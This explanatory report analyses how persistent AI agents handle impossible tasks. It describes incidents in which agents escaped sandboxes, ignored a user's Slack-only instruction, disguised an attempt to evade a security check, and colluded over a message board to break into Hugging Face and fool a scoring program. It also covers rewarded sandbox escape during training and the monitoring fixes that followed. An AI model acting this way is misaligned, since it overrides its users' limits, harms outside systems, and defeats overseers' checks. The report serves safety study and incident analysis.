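Anyone applying these results outside the laboratory needs to know how often real tasks are impossible. Suppose an agent correctly hands back 90 per cent of impossible tasks and wrongly hands back 5 per cent of possible ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 tasks.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Handed back correctly | Handed back wrongly | Share of reports that are right |
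|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

This agent looks excellent in a test with equal numbers of possible and impossible tasks, but in an office where one task in a hundred is impossible, six out of seven tasks it reported as impossible would actually be possible. Its users might well tell it to give up less often. Because researchers choose the proportion of impossible tasks in a test, an employer can't tell from a good score whether the agent will hand back too many tasks.

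Test designers also decide when an agent has enough evidence to stop. There is little to disagree about with a locked file, but nobody could specify in advance which step of a research project should convince an agent that the project will fail. The tests are also short. An agent that wastes 80 steps on a locked file loses a few minutes before the experiment ends, and it has no chance to look for help from other agents or start something that continues after the test.

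A model may do well or badly for reasons specific to the test. Cheng and colleagues found that some models gave correct answers even without the tools they needed, probably because they had seen the tasks in training. A model that recognises an artificial obstacle may also behave better than it would if it thought the obstacle was real. To find out, researchers would have to compare test results with how the same agents behave in real use.

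## What persistent AI agents have done in real use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained for very long tasks and was testing with its own staff. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way around the restriction.

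### Carrying on past a limit

In one test, OpenAI told the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model found a faster way. But the task came from a public contest whose rules call for submitting results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

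This task was achievable. The model had already made its discovery and could have finished by posting it on Slack. It carried on because it followed the contest's rules instead of its user's instruction.

Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission, but they may not have done so because they respected the restriction. OpenAI writes that they were less persistent and did not find a way out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that a model's failure to find a weakness is not reassuring if it was looking for one. An agent that stops only because it can't get past a limit will stop less often as it becomes more capable.

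In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it disguised the next one and told the user it was doing so.

Long runs also carry more risk because they give an agent more time to do something it shouldn't. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent per hour, the chance that it happens at least once in a 100-hour task is 9.5 per cent. An increase in incidents therefore doesn't by itself show that newer models are more inclined to break rules.

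OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and made four changes before restoring limited access.

1. It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this during long runs.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
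4. It let users see more of what the model was doing.

The second change addresses a gap in the theories of commitment, which mostly cover when an agent should drop its goal. An agent that forgets an instruction after ten hours may still pursue its goal but forget the limits on how to pursue it. The third change is for plans like the disguised attempt, in which each step can look harmless by itself.

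OpenAI then reran a few tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but doubted that forgetting was the main problem. He thought the model puts its goal above its instructions, and that the new safeguards mostly catch its attempts to break the rules without removing the cause. The disguised attempt supports his view, because the model plainly disguised it to evade a check. OpenAI's finding that the memory training kept the model within its limits for longer is evidence against his view. The reruns can't settle the question, because OpenAI gave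 no figures for how often the model still attempted prohibited actions.

### Impossible tasks in the Hugging Face incident

The next day, OpenAI disclosed a more serious case. During tests of hacking ability that July, its agents had escaped their closed environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The same day, the research organisation METR published the findings of its own investigation, which a researcher at Redwood Research had helped with.

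The agents were working on a test called ExploitGym. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to obtain a secret string. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because their flaws can't be used this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the test's makers put the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. This is lower than the makers' estimate, which may be too high, or models may have obtained some of the strings by forbidden means.

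About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agent that started the main message board had worked out that the flaw in its task could never give it the string it needed. It asked other agents for ideas instead of handing the task back.

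OpenAI and METR reached different conclusions about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) had in July. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents from the period when most agents joined the attack. The model classified about 60 per cent as mainly trying to understand the scoring, and about 30 per cent as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

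An agent that is trying to find a solution has a reason to stop once it learns that none exists. Many of these agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, but they kept going because they might still get a passing score.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the flaws, which was all they needed to pass. They thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR found that OpenAI hadn't included any such check. Like Bostrom's AI with its hundred paperclips, the agents kept working because they couldn't confirm that they had done enough.

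OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. Its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and they were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. METR's findings support the view that the messages contributed. Over 90 per cent of the agents already active on the board soon joined the attack, though one recognised it as malicious and stayed out.

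Training may have taught the agents not to stop. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, on a site with no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. An agent that handed the task back would presumably have received no reward, so a task that is impossible by accident can train an agent to break out. OpenAI found that this sort of behaviour became more common during one training run. It tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it can't easily ensure that every task is solvable when training at such a large scale.

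About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI called highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale, so size doesn't explain why most of the attacking agents ran on the research model. But the 95 per cent figure means little unless we know how many agents were running on each model in total. The research model had also trained while agents were using an earlier message board, so it may have learned to look for message boards. METR agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence about trained persistence comes only from OpenAI, although both investigations found evidence that impossible tasks contributed.

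The agents' instructions also seem to matter. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task with the instructions and software its customers use. OpenAI had shut off the research model after the incident, so these experiments presumably used other models.

People also missed a chance to stop the agents. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using the message board during an earlier ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also now monitors agents' reasoning during training and testing, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

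### Problems that may have no solution

The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from use had also disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced the result in May 2026. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem. Those who tried to prove the conjecture were pursuing an impossible goal, but an agent that stopped because they had failed would never have found the disproof.

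A single success doesn't show how often such persistence succeeds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test that also counts failures. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important problems associated with Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI model gets one attempt at each, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. It has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two, and the other four models solved none.

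Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and the model solved five problems in all. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

Some of these problems may have no reachable solution. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that a conjecture might be neither provable nor disprovable from the axioms that Lean uses. An agent working on such a problem could search forever. Accepting disproofs removes a more ordinary kind of impossible task, which is proving a false conjecture. Two of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions were disproofs, including one of a conjecture from 1931. If it had been told to prove those two conjectures, it could never have succeeded.

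The reasoning about the damaged disk applies here too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can solve a problem, and each attempt costs $300. If the model can solve it, each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success. The last column shows the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the problem is within reach | Cost of the next attempt per expected solution |
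|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $9,000 |
| 1 | 6.9% | $13,050 |
| 2 | 4.7% | $19,125 |
| 3 | 3.2% | About $28,200 |

If a solution is worth $20,000, the model should stop after three failures. Epoch AI's cost per solved problem also rose as it made more attempts. The original test cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved, though some of that money was spent solving the same problems again.

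These failures are better evidence about the limits of the model and its budget than about whether the problems can be solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. GPT-6 Astra hadn't solved twelve of those 17 for Epoch AI, and it had failed at least five of the twelve two or more times. Epoch AI could have been right to stop paying for attempts in August, but anyone who had concluded that these problems were unsolvable would have been proved wrong within two months.

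The budget may also have affected how the model worked. GPT-6 Astra could see how much of its budget was left, but Epoch AI didn't yet know the model's prices and had set them at about half their real level. So when the model had spent $300, the display showed only about $160. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the model paced its work by the displayed amount and might have behaved differently if it had seen the true one.

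Persistence could do little harm in this test. The agents had no internet access, and a separate program checked their proofs against its own copy of each problem, so an agent gained nothing by altering the copy it worked with. A hopeless attempt wasted a few hundred dollars. In ExploitGym, by contrast, agents could get the secret strings without solving the task, and they shared a service that gave them a way out.

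### What incident reports leave open

An incident report can show that something happened and often how, but it is a poor guide to frequency. OpenAI says its long-running model "often" kept trying, but doesn't say how many runs met a restriction or how many earlier models carried on in the same situation. Its good results have the same weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that successes with AI "are announced and failures are not".

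Some incidents are also easier to notice than others. Mowshowitz observed that when models escaped their sandboxes, it was mostly to report that they had finished a task. If a model escaped for another reason and did not report it, its developer might never find out.

None of these reports compares similar models with and without training for persistence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. To measure the effect of persistence training, a developer could train only one of two versions of a model to persist, give both the same tasks, including some impossible ones, and count how often each hands a task back.

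Developers also control much of what outsiders can examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the official starting date, but nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR says its report discloses any removals important to the conclusions.

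METR's investigators took no payment, but they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They also had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most too long for a person to read in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it read about.
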